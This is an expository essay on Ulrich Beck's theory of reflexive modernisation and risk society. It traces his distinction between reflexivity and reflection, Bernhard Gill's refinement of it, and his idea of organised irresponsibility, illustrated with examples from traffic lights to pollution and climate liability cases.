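# Reflection and reflexivity in Ulrich Beck's theory of modernisation, and what the distinction shows about technology

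## Ulrich Beck, industrial society and the problem of side effects

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist who argued that the side effects of industrial society's success were remaking the societies of the West. Some of these side effects were physical, such as pollution and radioactive fallout. Others were social, such as the weakening of lifelong jobs, class loyalties and fixed family roles. Beck called this change, which no parliament had voted for, "reflexive modernisation". He distinguished it from "reflection", the knowledge, debate and criticism through which people consciously deal with it. Sociologists have argued about that distinction ever since, and people who study technology have tried to apply it. Beck first set out the theory at length in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), published in English as *Risk Society* (1992).

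### Beck and his book

Beck came from Stolp in Pomerania, now Słupsk in Poland, and grew up in Hanover. He began a law degree in Freiburg in 1966 but left after a term to study sociology, philosophy, psychology and political science at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich (LMU). In the 1970s, according to LMU's career record, *Personal Data*, he worked at a research centre on occupations and the labour market. He then held chairs in Münster, Bamberg and, from 1992, Munich. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, the sociologists who introduced the English edition, trace Beck's ideas to his experience of studying institutions, whereas Anthony Giddens, the British sociologist who reached similar conclusions largely independently, started from abstract social theory. Beck also wrote constantly for newspapers, and in 2011 he sat on the German government's ethics commission on nuclear energy. He died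 unexpectedly in January 2015.

Suhrkamp published Beck's *Risk Society* on 25 September 1986. Five months earlier, on 26 April, a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and spread radioactivity across much of Europe. Readers took the book for a response to the accident or a prophecy of it. Veit Braun and Vicky Kluzik point out in Soziopolis' *Beck to the Future* (2026) that Beck could not have known about Chernobyl when he wrote the manuscript. The original preface, which he finished in Bamberg that April, mentions the risks of technology only in general terms, as one of many insecurities of the decade.

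In May Beck hurriedly added a second preface to the book. He wrote that earlier disasters had always left some border, real or symbolic, behind which the apparently unaffected could retreat, and that the fallout had put an end to these "others". Werner Glenewinkel and Erhard Treutner summarise the preface in HSPV NRW's *Risikogesellschaft* (2020) and also report his remark that the book could now pass for a flat description of the present. Beck took the argument to a wider public with his article *Die Gefahr verändert alles* ("Danger changes everything") in the weekly *Die Zeit* of 26 September 1986.

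The accident made the book famous and probably narrowed the way people read it. Only the first two of its eight chapters deal mainly with industrial hazards. Most of the rest is about class, family, work, science and politics, so a reader who knows Beck only as a theorist of reactors and poisons will miss how general his claim was.

### Modernisation and side effects

Beck used "modernisation" to mean the continuing growth of science, technology, industry, markets, law and administration, together with the social change that comes with it. He treated the plough, the steam locomotive and the microchip as visible signs of a deeper process that also changes how people earn a living, whom they live with, how they take part in politics and what they accept as knowledge.

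Industrial society was the form this process had taken in Europe and North America by the mid-twentieth century. In *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung* (2005), Beck and his collaborator Christoph Lau date its rise from the mid-nineteenth century and its peak to the 1960s. At that peak, a set of institutions supported one another: the nation state, the mass-production company, the nuclear family, organised bargaining between employers and unions, the welfare state, and a science that few people questioned.

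A side effect is a consequence that an action was not meant to bring about, even if somebody foresaw it. For example, old traffic lights used incandescent bulbs, which turn most of their electricity into heat. Cities replaced the bulbs with light-emitting diodes, which need a fraction of the power and last for years. In snowy places, the new lamps ran too cool to melt the snow that blew onto the lens, and drivers at some junctions could not see which colour was lit. The waste heat from the old bulbs had been clearing the lens, although no engineer had intended it to. Road departments sent out crews to brush off the snow, and some fitted heaters, which use up part of the electricity that the cities had hoped to save.

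The new lamp worked as its designers intended, and the improvement itself caused the problem. Beck built his theory on effects of this kind. Snow on a traffic light is a small matter, however, because the department that caused the problem can see it and deal with it, and nobody has to think differently about roads, electricity or government.

### From simple to reflexive modernity

Simple modernity, or first modernity, is Beck's term for the industrial order that treated all its side effects in roughly this way, as exceptions that some competent office would manage. People went along with it because, while hunger and poverty were urgent problems, smoke over the town seemed acceptable if it came with bread and wages.

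In the book's opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, Beck describes two developments that upset the bargain. Western welfare states had reduced material need so far that many people worried about being overweight instead of going hungry, which weakened the old excuse for side effects. Over the same period, industrial growth had released hazards on a new scale. Conflicts over who has to bear these hazards joined the existing conflicts over who gets the wealth. A risk society is one in which the hazards become a main subject of conflict. Beck thought West Germany had begun the transition by the early 1970s at the latest. Despite his book's title, he wrote in 1986 that people did not yet live in a risk society, though they no longer lived only with the conflicts of scarcity either.

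Beck also granted that risk is as old as human action. Columbus ran risks, but they were personal and suggested bravery, while radioactive waste endangers people who had no part in producing it, including some not yet born. Beck repeated a report that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on the fumes rather than drowning. People could smell that danger, and it came from too little sanitation. Toxins in food come instead from industrial abundance, and people eating it cannot taste or see them. Beck added that such hazards sooner or later reach the people who profit from making them, which he called a boomerang effect.

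The other half of Beck's theory, besides hazards, rests on the claim that industrial society had never been fully modern. It professed universal principles, such as civil rights, equality and the habit of doubting and arguing, but its institutions applied them selectively. For example, industrial society made the nuclear family the normal way to live, yet the family gave men and women their roles by birth, which Beck compared to feudal rank. As modernisation goes on, more women take paid work, divorce becomes more common, and the old division of roles starts to break down. The spread of labour markets and the idea of equality into the household is enough to cause this, even if nobody attacks the family.

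Similarly, scientists doubted everything about the objects they studied, but their profession shielded the foundations and consequences of their own work from that doubt. When critics apply scientific scepticism to science itself, scientific methods spread further and scientists lose some of their authority. Democratic politics also made an exception for new technologies. Voters elected parliaments, but businesses and laboratories decided which technologies to introduce and needed no justification beyond "progress".

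Reflexive modernity, or second modernity, is the order that emerges when continuing modernisation has worn down the institutions of the first. Industrial society leaves the stage without a revolution or a decisive election, in Beck's image "on the tip-toes of normality, via the back stairs of side effects". Beck compared this with the nineteenth century, when modernisation dissolved a feudal, agrarian world and produced the industrial society it was now dissolving. But the nineteenth-century modernisers faced a world of tradition and a nature still to be mastered, both outside themselves, while their successors face mostly the results of earlier modernisation.

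Beck and Lau later turned this into a criterion. Modernisation counts as reflexive when it increasingly has to cope with problems of its own making and, in doing so, reaches the limits of established distinctions and solutions. The snowed-up traffic light meets the first condition but not the second. The family meets both, since courts, tax offices and statisticians have to decide afresh what a family is.

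By the end of his career, Beck's theory had three strands, which LMU Munich lists as world risk society, forced individualisation and cosmopolitisation. Forced individualisation means that people have to shape their own lives because class and family no longer determine how they live. Cosmopolitisation means that lives and problems increasingly cross national borders, while politics and most sociology still operate within them.

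### Why not "postmodern"?

In the 1980s many writers described the same upheavals as the arrival of a postmodern age, in which people had lost faith in reason, science and progress. Beck opened his book by objecting to the prefix "post". He complained that it hints at something beyond the present without naming it, and that it stays tied to whatever it claims to have left behind. He joked that the notion of a post-Enlightenment was so dark that even a cat would hesitate to go in.

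His more serious reason was that the changes described above came from modern principles spreading into areas that industrial society had kept closed to them. Greater equality was dissolving the industrial family, and greater scepticism was depriving scientists of their unquestioned authority. Beck therefore held that the West was becoming more modern, and that people were seeing "not the end but the beginning of modernity". He also counted the environmental and other protest movements of the time among modernity's products because they applied modern criticism to modern industry, although many observers thought them hostile to modernity.

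Some of this dispute is about the word "modernity". Beck identified modernity with its principles. Anyone who identifies it with the institutions of 1960, such as the factory, the male breadwinner and the sovereign nation state, can reasonably conclude from the same facts that it is ending. Beck's choice matters in practice, because if the trouble comes from the continued application of modern principles, neither returning to the certainties of the industrial age nor rejecting reason and science will remedy it. He made this argument against two camps of his day, those who defended a nineteenth-century Enlightenment and those who would abandon the whole project.

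### A misleading word

Beck used "reflexive modernisation" to mean something closer to a reflex than to reflection, though the phrase can suggest a society that has become thoughtful about itself. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks before the patient has thought about it. The word also has a grammatical sense, since the action of a reflexive verb falls back on whoever performs it. Beck's idea is close to a combination of the two, in which the consequences of modernisation fall back on modern society without anyone having decided that they should.

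Beck was partly to blame for the confusion. In 1986 he wrote that modernisation was becoming reflexive because it was "becoming its own theme", which sounds like a society discussing itself.

In their introduction to *Risk Society*, Lash and Wynne describe British farm workers who reported that herbicides were damaging their health. The government referred the matter to its Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, who consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. Under further pressure, the committee repeated its finding but added the condition that manufacturers produce the herbicide correctly and workers use it correctly. The farm workers knew that this condition was often not met. Instructions got lost, proper spraying equipment and protective clothing were lacking, and the job had to be done whatever the weather. Lash and Wynne argue that a "reflexive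 learning process" would have brought the assumptions behind this condition into the open and drawn on what the workers knew.

That is sound advice to a committee, but in the terms Beck later adopted it describes reflection. Reflexivity comes earlier, when more productive agriculture begins to harm the people who work in it, and it does not depend on a committee discussing the harm.

### The Munich centre and the book after forty years

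Beck had warned that the book was not empirical research and came "without any methodological safeguards". According to the encyclopedia entry *reflexive modernization*, some critics object that the concept is too abstract to test, even in principle.

The largest attempt to meet that objection was a research centre in Munich, which Beck founded and the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded from 1 July 1999 to 30 June 2009. According to LMU Munich's *Research Program 'Reflexive Modernization'*, its guiding question was whether concepts from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries can still describe the societies of the twenty-first. The researchers were to look first for cases where the basic institutions of simple modernity were becoming less effective, then for new arrangements that the old categories could not describe, and finally to examine what the change meant for the exercise of power.

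The funder's record, DFG's *SFB 536*, lists twenty research projects from sociology, history, philosophy, political science and other fields. One team studied couples who live together but keep their finances separate, and another studied the future of official statistics. A third, which Beck led with two colleagues, looked for reflexive modernisation in early modern Europe, a surprising choice if the process began in the 1970s.

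Midway through the centre's life, Beck and Lau accepted that the burden of proof lay with them and that the programme might fail empirically. They also conceded that any division of history into epochs is partly arbitrary. They drew the line between first and second modernity for a pragmatic reason, to make sociologists look for changes that their usual categories would lead them to dismiss as marginal. This is a reasonable defence of the distinction as a research tool, but it claims less than Beck did in 1986, when he announced a break in history.

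The book sold some 60,000 copies in its first five years. Lash and Wynne note that few works of post-war social science other than textbooks have sold as many. In 1990 the German Sociological Association named its conference "The Modernization of Modernization?" in an oblique reference to Beck. Braun and Kluzik count 25 printings and, relying on an obituary in *Der Spiegel*, translations into 35 languages, while LMU Munich gives the number of languages only as "more than 25". Braun and Kluzik write that for about two decades large parts of German sociology seemed unable to get past Beck's theses.

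The book has disappeared from most sociology curricula in Germany, and sociologists cannot assume that their colleagues know what is in it. Braun and Kluzik suggest that this may be partly because Beck's school has gone quiet. Beck is dead, his wife and collaborator Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim died in 2025, and the remaining members of the Munich circle share no recognisable programme. The book's content has aged better than its reputation. Although it dates from a time when Germans still had to register a telephone line with the federal post office, Braun and Kluzik found in it the erosion of scientific expertise, grassroots movements that no longer want to leave politics to parties, working from home and an unconditional basic income.

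## Reflexivity as self-confrontation, reflection as knowledge

Beck distinguished reflexivity from reflection in *Die Erfindung des Politischen* ("The Invention of the Political", 1993), seven years after *Risk Society*. He defined reflexivity as a process in which a modern society comes up against the results of its own modernisation. People go on adding knowledge, laws, industry, trade and paid work until these begin to obstruct themselves or one another. Nobody steers the process, and at first nobody is aware of it. Reflection may follow, when people bring the resulting conflicts into public view, argue about them and perhaps agree to restrain themselves. The German sociologist Bernhard Gill summarises the definition this way in *Reflexive Modernisierung und technisch-industriell erzeugte Umweltprobleme* (1999), and adds Beck's claim that reflexivity is necessary for reflection but does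 not guarantee it.

The definition is harder to apply than it looks, partly because Beck used one adjective for both processes in 1986 and occasionally still did after he had separated them.

### One adjective for two processes

Beck's 1986 phrase "becoming its own theme" comes from a passage about managing risks. He wrote that questions of how to develop and use technologies were giving way to questions of how to handle their risks, and he listed the ways of handling them as discovering, administering, acknowledging, avoiding and concealing. People do all of these things knowingly. An official, for example, must know of a hazard to conceal it. By the 1993 definition, the passage therefore describes reflection, though it directly follows the statement that modernisation is becoming reflexive.

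In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, Beck likewise defined risk as a systematic way of dealing with hazards that modernisation has brought about. People cannot sense radioactivity or toxins, so the risks these pose exist at first only in what people know, or think they know, about them, and scientists, lawyers and journalists can magnify or minimise them. Reversing a formula of Marx's, Beck argued that class position shapes what people think, but in matters of risk "consciousness determines being". If this were the whole theory, it would leave no room for a self-confrontation that nobody notices.

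Yet Beck also wrote, one page before that formula, that unknown and unintended consequences were becoming a dominant force in history and society. People cannot make a theme of a consequence they do not yet know about. His image of industrial society leaving by the back stairs also describes a change that happens unnoticed, which is what he later called reflexivity.

The 1986 book already outlines the sequence Beck set out later. In the preface he described an early stage at which the hazards of industry pass as "latent side effects", and a later one at which, after public criticism and scientific investigation, they come "out of the closet" and move to the centre of politics. He called both stages reflexive, so readers had good grounds for taking the word to mean either self-confrontation or learning. Lash and Wynne, in their introduction to the English edition, read it as a learning process.

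### How Beck separated them

English-speaking readers met the distinction in "The Reinvention of Politics", Beck's essay in *Reflexive Modernization* (1994), the book he wrote with Giddens and Lash. Giddens and Lash used "reflexivity" mostly for forms of knowledge and interpretation, which gave Beck a practical reason to insist on his own sense. He meant, above all, the self-confrontation that occurs as industrial society becomes risk society.

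He also narrowed the definition to confrontation with effects that industrial society cannot absorb by its own standards, which excludes nuisances that the existing authorities can clear up. Politicians, scientists and the public may later reflect on the transition, but he warned against concluding that their reflection brought it about. Beck gave essentially the same definition in "Risk Society and the Provident State" (1996), an essay on why insurance and welfare institutions struggle with the newer hazards.

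Beck did not keep strictly to this distinction. In a lecture given in Prague in June 1995 and published in Czech as *Nalézání politična* (1996), he defined reflexive modernisation as the self-transformation of industrial society, adding in brackets that this is not the same as self-reflection on the transformation. Up to this point, the definition is the same as in 1993.

But in the same lecture Beck called reflexive modernisation a slogan for forming groups, comparable to Dadaism or Expressionism in art. He also spoke of "attempts" at it, although people cannot attempt something that happens to them without their knowledge. His main example, that democracy was becoming reflexive, has the same difficulty. He cited the women's movement, which had questioned the boundary between public and private life because that boundary kept women's problems invisible. He called this self-questioning, which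 is reflection. By his own definition, only the changes in work and family that had made the old boundary hard to defend would count as reflexivity. His remark that democracy was undergoing a real experiment, as opposed to a thought experiment at a desk, comes closer to that definition. People live through the results of a real experiment of this sort whether or not anyone has planned to observe them.

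Ten years later Beck and Lau glossed reflexivity as "side effect" and reflection as "intention", and referred readers to a 2004 chapter on the two notions by Beck and the sociologist Boris Holzer. They were answering the German sociologist Richard Münch, who had objected that modern people had reflected on modernity from its beginnings. Beck and Lau agreed, but thought Münch had missed the point, because the change lay in what happened to the side effects. In their view, the institutions of first modernity had repeatedly turned the uncertainties they produced back into certainties, clear distinctions and standard arrangements, and had justified the drawbacks as necessary for progress. They could no longer do so without difficulty.

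The later contrast between side effect and intention sorts effects by whether anyone was aiming at them, whereas Beck's 1993 test was whether anyone was aware of them. The two tests often classify the same effect differently. Nobody built a factory in order to blacken the washing in the next street, so the soot was a side effect, but everybody who hung out washing knew about it.

Reflection can also have side effects. In a footnote, Beck and Lau list ways that the basic institutions of first modernity break down. One is reflection on the foundations of rationality, as when philosophers of science examined what scientific claims rest on. The philosophers did this deliberately, but they need not have intended the loss of scientific authority to which they contributed. Here reflection comes first and produces an unintended change, which reverses the order Beck gave in 1993.

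The texts are easiest to reconcile if an effect of modernisation counts as reflexivity only when nobody intended it and it takes hold before people recognise it as a result of their own actions.

### From unnoticed change to public debate

An air conditioner cools a flat by pumping its heat into the street, along with heat from the electricity the machine uses. One machine makes no difference, but in a dense quarter where most flats have one, the night air can become noticeably warmer, so residents run their machines for longer and warm the street further. This warming is an unintended effect of households cooling their flats so they can sleep.

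Reflexivity in this example does not require ignorance of physics. An engineer could have predicted the effect, and everybody on the street can feel it. The residents just haven't connected the hot nights to their own machines, and they could go years without doing so because hot weather is a plausible explanation.

Reflection begins when somebody makes the connection and others take it up. In Gill's summary of Beck, people at this stage become publicly aware of a conflict and may also respond to it by limiting themselves. Neighbours who argue every summer about their air conditioners but never agree on anything have become aware of the conflict without limiting themselves.

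A definition with only two stages has no obvious place for awareness that people keep private. Lash and Wynne describe sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium after Chernobyl. The contamination lasted far longer than scientists had predicted, and many farmers suspected that some of it had come earlier from the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield. In long interviews they gave cogent reasons for thinking so, but they were reluctant to say it openly because sons, daughters and friends worked at Sellafield, and some of the farmers worked there part-time themselves. Lash and Wynne call this "private reflexivity" and treat it as the basis on which a public form may or may not develop. In Beck's vocabulary it is reflection that has not yet become public, since the farmers had made a connection, rightly or wrongly, but for good reasons had not made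 it a political matter.

The first stage does not guarantee the second, because people can experience an effect without understanding its cause. Gill makes this point against Beck's 1988 phrase "objective counterforce of danger", which suggests that hazards will sooner or later push a society to deal with them. An event can become a scandal only if people already have a way to perceive it and a standard for judging it. In the case of the hot street, these are temperature records and the idea that a city owes its residents bearable nights.

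In the old industrial countries, Gill argues, the means of reflection grew at roughly the same time as the hazards. They came from growing prosperity, democratisation, longer schooling, individualisation and more capable public administration, not from the hazards themselves. Elsewhere, large industry arrived without these means of reflection. Writing in 1999, Gill named China, India and the successor states of the Soviet Union as countries that could do themselves great physical damage but had not yet developed a matching capacity for reflection. He cited Chernobyl and the 1984 gas disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, as the best-known warnings.

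Gill also describes how the process can stop early. If a society ignores the early signs, the damage grows, becomes harder to repair, and weakens the economy that would have to pay for the repair. The young move away, and the old stay behind and die slowly. In that case modernisation of either kind goes into reverse, and public reflection may never come. Beck had already allowed for this by calling reflexivity insufficient for reflection, but his phrase about a counterforce of danger is hard to reconcile with his own definition.

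In the Prague lecture, Beck argued that reflexive modernisation has no fixed political direction, even where it does lead to reflection. He gave the example of Germany in 1994, where conservative and Social Democratic politicians were demanding new laws against organised crime, including wider powers to tap telephones and a loosening of the strict separation between police and secret services. Beck saw these politicians as questioning the foundations of liberal democracy just as the protest movements did, except that the politicians wanted less liberal democracy.

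### Four cases

If reflexivity and reflection are separate things, all four combinations should be possible. The air conditioner can supply an example of each.

| | Public reflection | No public reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflexivity** | A city engineer measures the night air, traces part of the warmth to the machines, and the council argues about a limit. | Residents blame the weather and buy stronger machines. |
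| **No reflexivity** | Councillors in a cooler town, where hardly anyone owns a machine, read the engineer's report and debate building rules in advance. | A farmer cools one bedroom. The heat drifts off over the fields, and nobody has any reason to discuss it. |

Beck's sequence runs along the top row from right to left. Residents live with the hot nights and may later argue about them. But the engineer's report does not cool the street, and a society can reflect on an effect, act on it and still have to live with it. *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* contains a probable example. In 1985 the West German government's council of environmental experts reported that breast milk often contained significant concentrations of DDT and two related poisons. All three had been ingredients of pesticides and herbicides that were by then off the market, though the council did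 not determine where the residues came from.

The cooler town is a difficult case for Beck because its councillors reflect before any harm has occurred, which should not happen if reflexivity is necessary for reflection. Reflection also came before harm, on a larger scale, with genetic engineering, which scientists and critics began to question in the 1970s, before anyone had used it widely or been harmed by it.

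Beck's claim can still hold if the reflexivity it requires may have happened somewhere else. The councillors learned from another city's hot nights. Gill similarly attributes the early debate on genetic engineering to painful experience with what people had not known about earlier technologies, which had taught them to expect the unexpected. On this reading, somebody must have had an unpleasant surprise before a society starts looking for the next one. That is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that each debate about a technology follows from effects that technology has already had. If the claim is only that people cannot discover an effect before it exists, it is true of everything and we learn nothing from it about modernity in particular.

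In 1986 Beck had drawn the distinction between reflexivity and reflection less strictly. He wrote of the risks of "actually or potentially utilized technologies", and a technology that nobody has used yet can only be a subject of reflection.

Reflection without reflexivity also includes false alarms. If the councillors are wrong, because the town is windy and would never have warmed up, they have still reflected. If their rules keep the machines out, they will probably never find out that they were wrong. Gill accepts that for this reason nobody can prove how much good precaution does when people act on uncertain knowledge. He thinks it has probably done a lot of good, since life expectancy in rich countries was still rising when he wrote. People there were physically rather safe but felt increasingly unsafe, a paradox he attributes to their sharing the decision-makers' doubts. If he is right,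 the amount of public worry is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

Where the farmhouse belongs among the four cases depends on which effects one considers. The farmer's machine does not warm the surrounding air enough to matter. But if its electricity comes from a coal-fired power station, the carbon dioxide adds to everyone else's emissions, and with respect to the climate the farmer belongs in the top row. "No reflexivity" therefore always means no reflexivity of a particular kind.

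People who have not noticed an effect also cannot tell whether they are in the upper or the lower cell on the right-hand side of the table. Gill gives the example of burning coal in the nineteenth century, when people saw the soot but not yet the effect on the climate. An observer in 1850 would have filled in the table for carbon dioxide differently from an observer today, and with equal confidence. An observer who diagnoses reflexivity without reflection has to know something that the people observed do not, either because time has passed or because the observer has better instruments.

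The table also leaves out the stricter condition of 1994. A warm street, like the snowed-up traffic lights, is a minor problem for a competent planning office. It would come closer to Beck's subject if the planning office, the power company and the health department each had a good reason to consider the heat someone else's responsibility, and no existing rule could settle which was right.

### Gill's three terms

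Gill wanted more precise terms because, he reported, sociologists suspected that reflexive modernisation was an empty formula that fitted everything, since readers could interpret it as they pleased. He thought the theory was worth keeping only if it supplied distinctions that evidence could contradict.

He complains that Beck sometimes used "reflexivity" for natural processes, such as a pollutant damaging a forest, and sometimes for social ones, such as a conflict over the damage, without saying which he meant. This left Beck open to a standard objection from sociologists who hold that society consists of what people perceive and communicate. They argue that an effect nobody perceives does not exist for society, so it makes no sense to say that a society confronts itself without knowing it.

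Gill responds with three terms where Beck had two. Natural reflexivity is the physical effect, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Social reflexivity is the process in which people notice, raise and dispute a particular effect. Reflection is the process of settling the dispute, in which the parties accept the complaint or reject it with reasons, and somebody makes a decision.

| The hot street | Beck (from 1993) | Gill |
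|---|---|---|
| The machines warm the night air, and nobody makes the connection. | Reflexivity | Natural reflexivity |
| Residents and the council notice the connection and argue about it. | Reflection | Social reflexivity |
| The council adopts a limit, or turns it down and gives its reasons. | Reflection, if it comes to that | Reflection |

The advantage of Gill's terms is clearest in the bottom two rows. Beck's vocabulary has one name for both a council that has been quarrelling for twenty years and a council that has adopted a rule. With Gill's terms, we can ask separately how long people took to notice an effect and how long they then took to decide. The two delays may have different causes, such as a missing thermometer for the first and strong interests on both sides for the second. Gill uses the three terms to follow conflicts over smelter smoke, chlorofluorocarbons and genetic engineering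 through the same steps.

His terms also answer the objection about perception. Gill points out that to speak of natural reflexivity, one needs to assume only that there can be effects nobody has observed, without naming any. Once someone names a particular effect, it becomes a social matter, and the constructivists are right that perception, blame and judgement then follow rules of their own, so people may argue over an effect that turns out to be slight while overlooking one that is killing them.

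Gill's change of terms is confusing because it classes the public perception of a side effect as reflexivity, while Beck called it reflection. Readers who apply one writer's definitions to the other's sentences will misunderstand them. For Beck, "reflexivity leads to conflict" means that one stage may bring about the next. For Gill, social reflexivity already includes conflict. Beck also meant the word to suggest a reflex, which a dispute between foresters and smelter managers does not resemble.

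Gill's scheme is also narrower than Beck's theory. He built it for environmental problems, but half of what Beck wanted to explain does not stem from a physical effect. For some time, for example, many people did not understand the loosening of family roles as a consequence of modernisation. During that time the change fitted neither of Gill's categories, because nothing physical had gone wrong, as natural reflexivity requires, and people had not yet noticed the effect and raised it, as social reflexivity requires.

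Gill mentions in passing that one could also speak of latent and manifest reflexivity instead of "natural" and "social". In a footnote he applies these words to the coal fires, where the soot was manifest and the effect on the climate latent. These labels avoid this trouble because latent reflexivity can be physical or social. It covers the carbon dioxide and the changing family equally well, and it keeps Beck's idea that a society can alter its own foundations before anyone has described the change.

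## Why modernisation can undercut itself unseen

Beck gave several reasons for thinking that a society can change its own foundations before anybody notices. He spread them over many books and never set them out in order, but together they form an argument with four premises.

1. People who run modern institutions answer most problems with more of what they already do: more knowledge, technology, trade and administration.
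2. This activity has side effects, which build up outside the view of the institutions that cause them.
3. Courts, regulators and insurers judge harms by their own standards. They look for proof that one party caused one injury, for exposure above a set limit, or for a loss that an insurer can price. The newer harms escape these standards.
4. The side effects therefore weaken the authority of the institutions, although no opponent has defeated them and nobody has planned the change.

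Beck concluded that modern societies are changing because modernisation succeeds, not because it fails.

### More of the same

A firm that slows down to avoid a harm that may never occur loses business to firms that do not. In *Reflexive Modernisierung und technisch-industriell erzeugte Umweltprobleme*, Gill adds that such harms are uncertain and come late, and that the public may have to pay for them. Under strong competition, managers therefore have sound commercial reasons to put this year's profit first.

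Beck thought that the hazards also feed growth. People can eat only so much, he wrote in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, but hazards are "a bottomless barrel of demands". The same company can sell a pesticide, a test for its residues and a filter that removes them from water.

Modernisation's tendency to undercut itself does not seem to be specific to capitalism. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose comments on the theory Beck and Lau discuss, traced the constant change in modern societies mainly to the way a capitalist economy interlocks with organised science. If the market were the main cause, a society with a different economy could avoid the problem. The best evidence against this is the communist countries, whose planners answered to no shareholders yet built heavy industry on a vast scale with little regard for its side effects.

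The objection that modern institutions also stop things is harder to answer. West Germany, for example, took DDT off the market. Beck could reply that a ban is itself more law, based on more research and enforced by more officials. But then expansion and restraint would both support the premise, and no evidence could count against it. The premise makes more sense as the claim that institutions mostly expand, though they sometimes restrain themselves.

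### Effects that land somewhere else

A ministry is responsible for one country and one policy field, and its minister thinks on the timescale of a term of office. In *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, Beck listed three ways in which the newer hazards exceed these limits. They cross borders, as greenhouse gases do. They take a long time to appear, as with nuclear waste. Their chains of cause and effect are so long, as in a financial crisis, that nobody can say with confidence who did what to whom.

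Social side effects go unseen in a similar way. The institutions of industrial society supported one another, so a change in one causes trouble in the next. Beck and Lau speak of "side effects of side effects" and mention Hartz IV, the German reform of 2005 that cut benefits for many of the long-term unemployed and pressed them to take whatever work there was. More flexible labour markets force people to organise their lives as individuals, which puts further strain on the nuclear family and in turn makes people easier to employ flexibly. An official who judges the reform by the unemployment figures will not see what it does to families.

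Remedies can also hide an effect. In Gill's account of environmental policy, authorities first dealt with pollution by spreading it over a wider area. Later they replaced known pollutants with new processes and technologies whose effects nobody yet knew, which moved the problem into the future.

Modernisation can undercut itself unseen even in societies that monitor themselves more closely than any before them. Modern states have environment agencies, statistical offices and satellites, and they find side effects all the time. But monitoring works best for effects that somebody has already thought to measure, and research raises new questions as fast as it settles old ones.

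The objection is still partly right. Officials counted divorces every year, so the decline of the standard family did not take place out of sight. People missed that the figures showed a change in the institution because they treated each year's divorces as exceptions to a norm that still held. "Unseen" therefore covers at least two situations: nobody has the data, or people have the data but nobody has drawn the conclusion. The premise is true of both, but the second is much easier to correct.

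### Who has to prove what

Beck's 1988 book *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes") is subtitled "Organised Irresponsibility", his phrase for rules under which people widely acknowledge a harm but can hold nobody to account for it. One of his examples was a lead crystal factory at Altenstadt in Bavaria. Dust containing lead and arsenic fell on the town, and residents had rashes, nausea and headaches. Nobody disputed that the factory gave off the dust. But three other glassworks nearby gave off the same pollutants, and the criminal case ended with a modest payment instead of a conviction.

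An invented example shows why a case like this is so hard to win. Suppose people in a town fall ill when more than 10 units of lead dust reach them in a day. Four factories each send them 4 units, 16 in total, and each factory keeps within its permit of 5 units.

A resident sues the first factory. The usual test of causation is whether the illness would have happened without the defendant. Without the first factory, 12 units of lead would still have reached the town, more than enough to make people ill. By this test, the first factory did not cause the illness, and neither did any of the other three. Yet if all four had closed, nobody would have fallen ill. If a fifth factory opens, the residents will breathe in more lead, and each owner will have an even better defence.

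Nobody in this town has broken a rule or told a lie, and the owners have not conspired. The irresponsibility is "organised" in the sense that it comes from a test of causation that works well when one cart runs over one pedestrian, and from a permit system that covers each chimney separately.

Beck called the rules that decide such cases "relations of definition". They determine who says whether a product is dangerous, who must prove it, what counts as proof, who may demand information from whom, and who decides on compensation. He modelled the term on Marx's "relations of production", the arrangements under which some people own the factories and others work in them. The comparison is meant to show that these rules are a form of power. In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) argued that they let powerful actors maximise risks for others and minimise their own.

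Officials have sometimes written the rules for this purpose. Gill mentions that the Prussian trade administration of the nineteenth century knew that science could not provide certainty about factory pollution. Neighbours could object under local law, and experts for the two sides argued at length. The administration wanted to help industry, so it centralised the permits and changed the rules of evidence to stop these arguments from hindering it.

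A recent German case has the same structure as the invented town, with millions of sources instead of four. The claimants wanted to stop two carmakers from selling vehicles with combustion engines from 2030. Clifford Chance's *No liability for climate change under German civil law* (2026) explains that they argued the cars would use up much of the carbon dioxide that Germany may still emit, and that parliament would then have to pass stricter laws restricting their freedom. They did not sue over floods or heat. According to the law firm Freshfields, the amounts at issue were 604 million tonnes for one manufacturer and 516 million for the other, from cars put on the market between January 2022 and October 2030.

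The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the claims in March 2026. It held that no binding carbon budget applies to individual companies, and that carmakers who comply with the existing regulations are not liable under German tort law. So no rule connects the national limit to the companies whose products use up a large part of it.

The case is an imperfect example of organised irresponsibility, because the court did say who is responsible. *Germany's Federal Court of Justice Rejects Climate Cases Against German Automakers* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that represented Mercedes-Benz, reports that the judges regarded the division of emissions among private actors as a matter for the legislature. Voters can replace a legislature, so anyone who thinks elections should settle such questions will see an ordinary division of labour between courts and parliament. It becomes organised irresponsibility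 only if parliament also fails to address the question.

Legislators and judges can also change the rules of proof. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California decided a case about DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Under this rule, each factory in the invented town would pay a quarter of the damages.

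This is the best objection to the third premise, because it means the newer harms escape only the current rules. Beck agreed that the relations of definition could change, though he called changing them "a truly Herculean task". He needs only the weaker claim that the rules change more slowly than the harms, and the forty years since the Altenstadt case are consistent with this.

### Limits and averages

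Regulators who set exposure limits do not need to find a culprit, so one might expect them to do better than courts. Gill describes their approach as a double "as if". They act as if a suspected link between a substance and an illness were certain, and as if any exposure below the limit were harmless. Neither assumption is quite true, but together they turn an open scientific question into a rule that a factory inspector can apply.

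Beck objected that such rules can hide the people who are worst off. He cited the 1985 report in which West Germany's environmental experts found lead exposure "not dangerous on average". If one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. Likewise, average exposure can be harmless while some groups take in a dangerous amount because of their work, their diet or where they live. Limits for single products have a related weakness. Each food in a meal may contain an insignificant trace of a substance, but nobody has set a limit for the whole meal.

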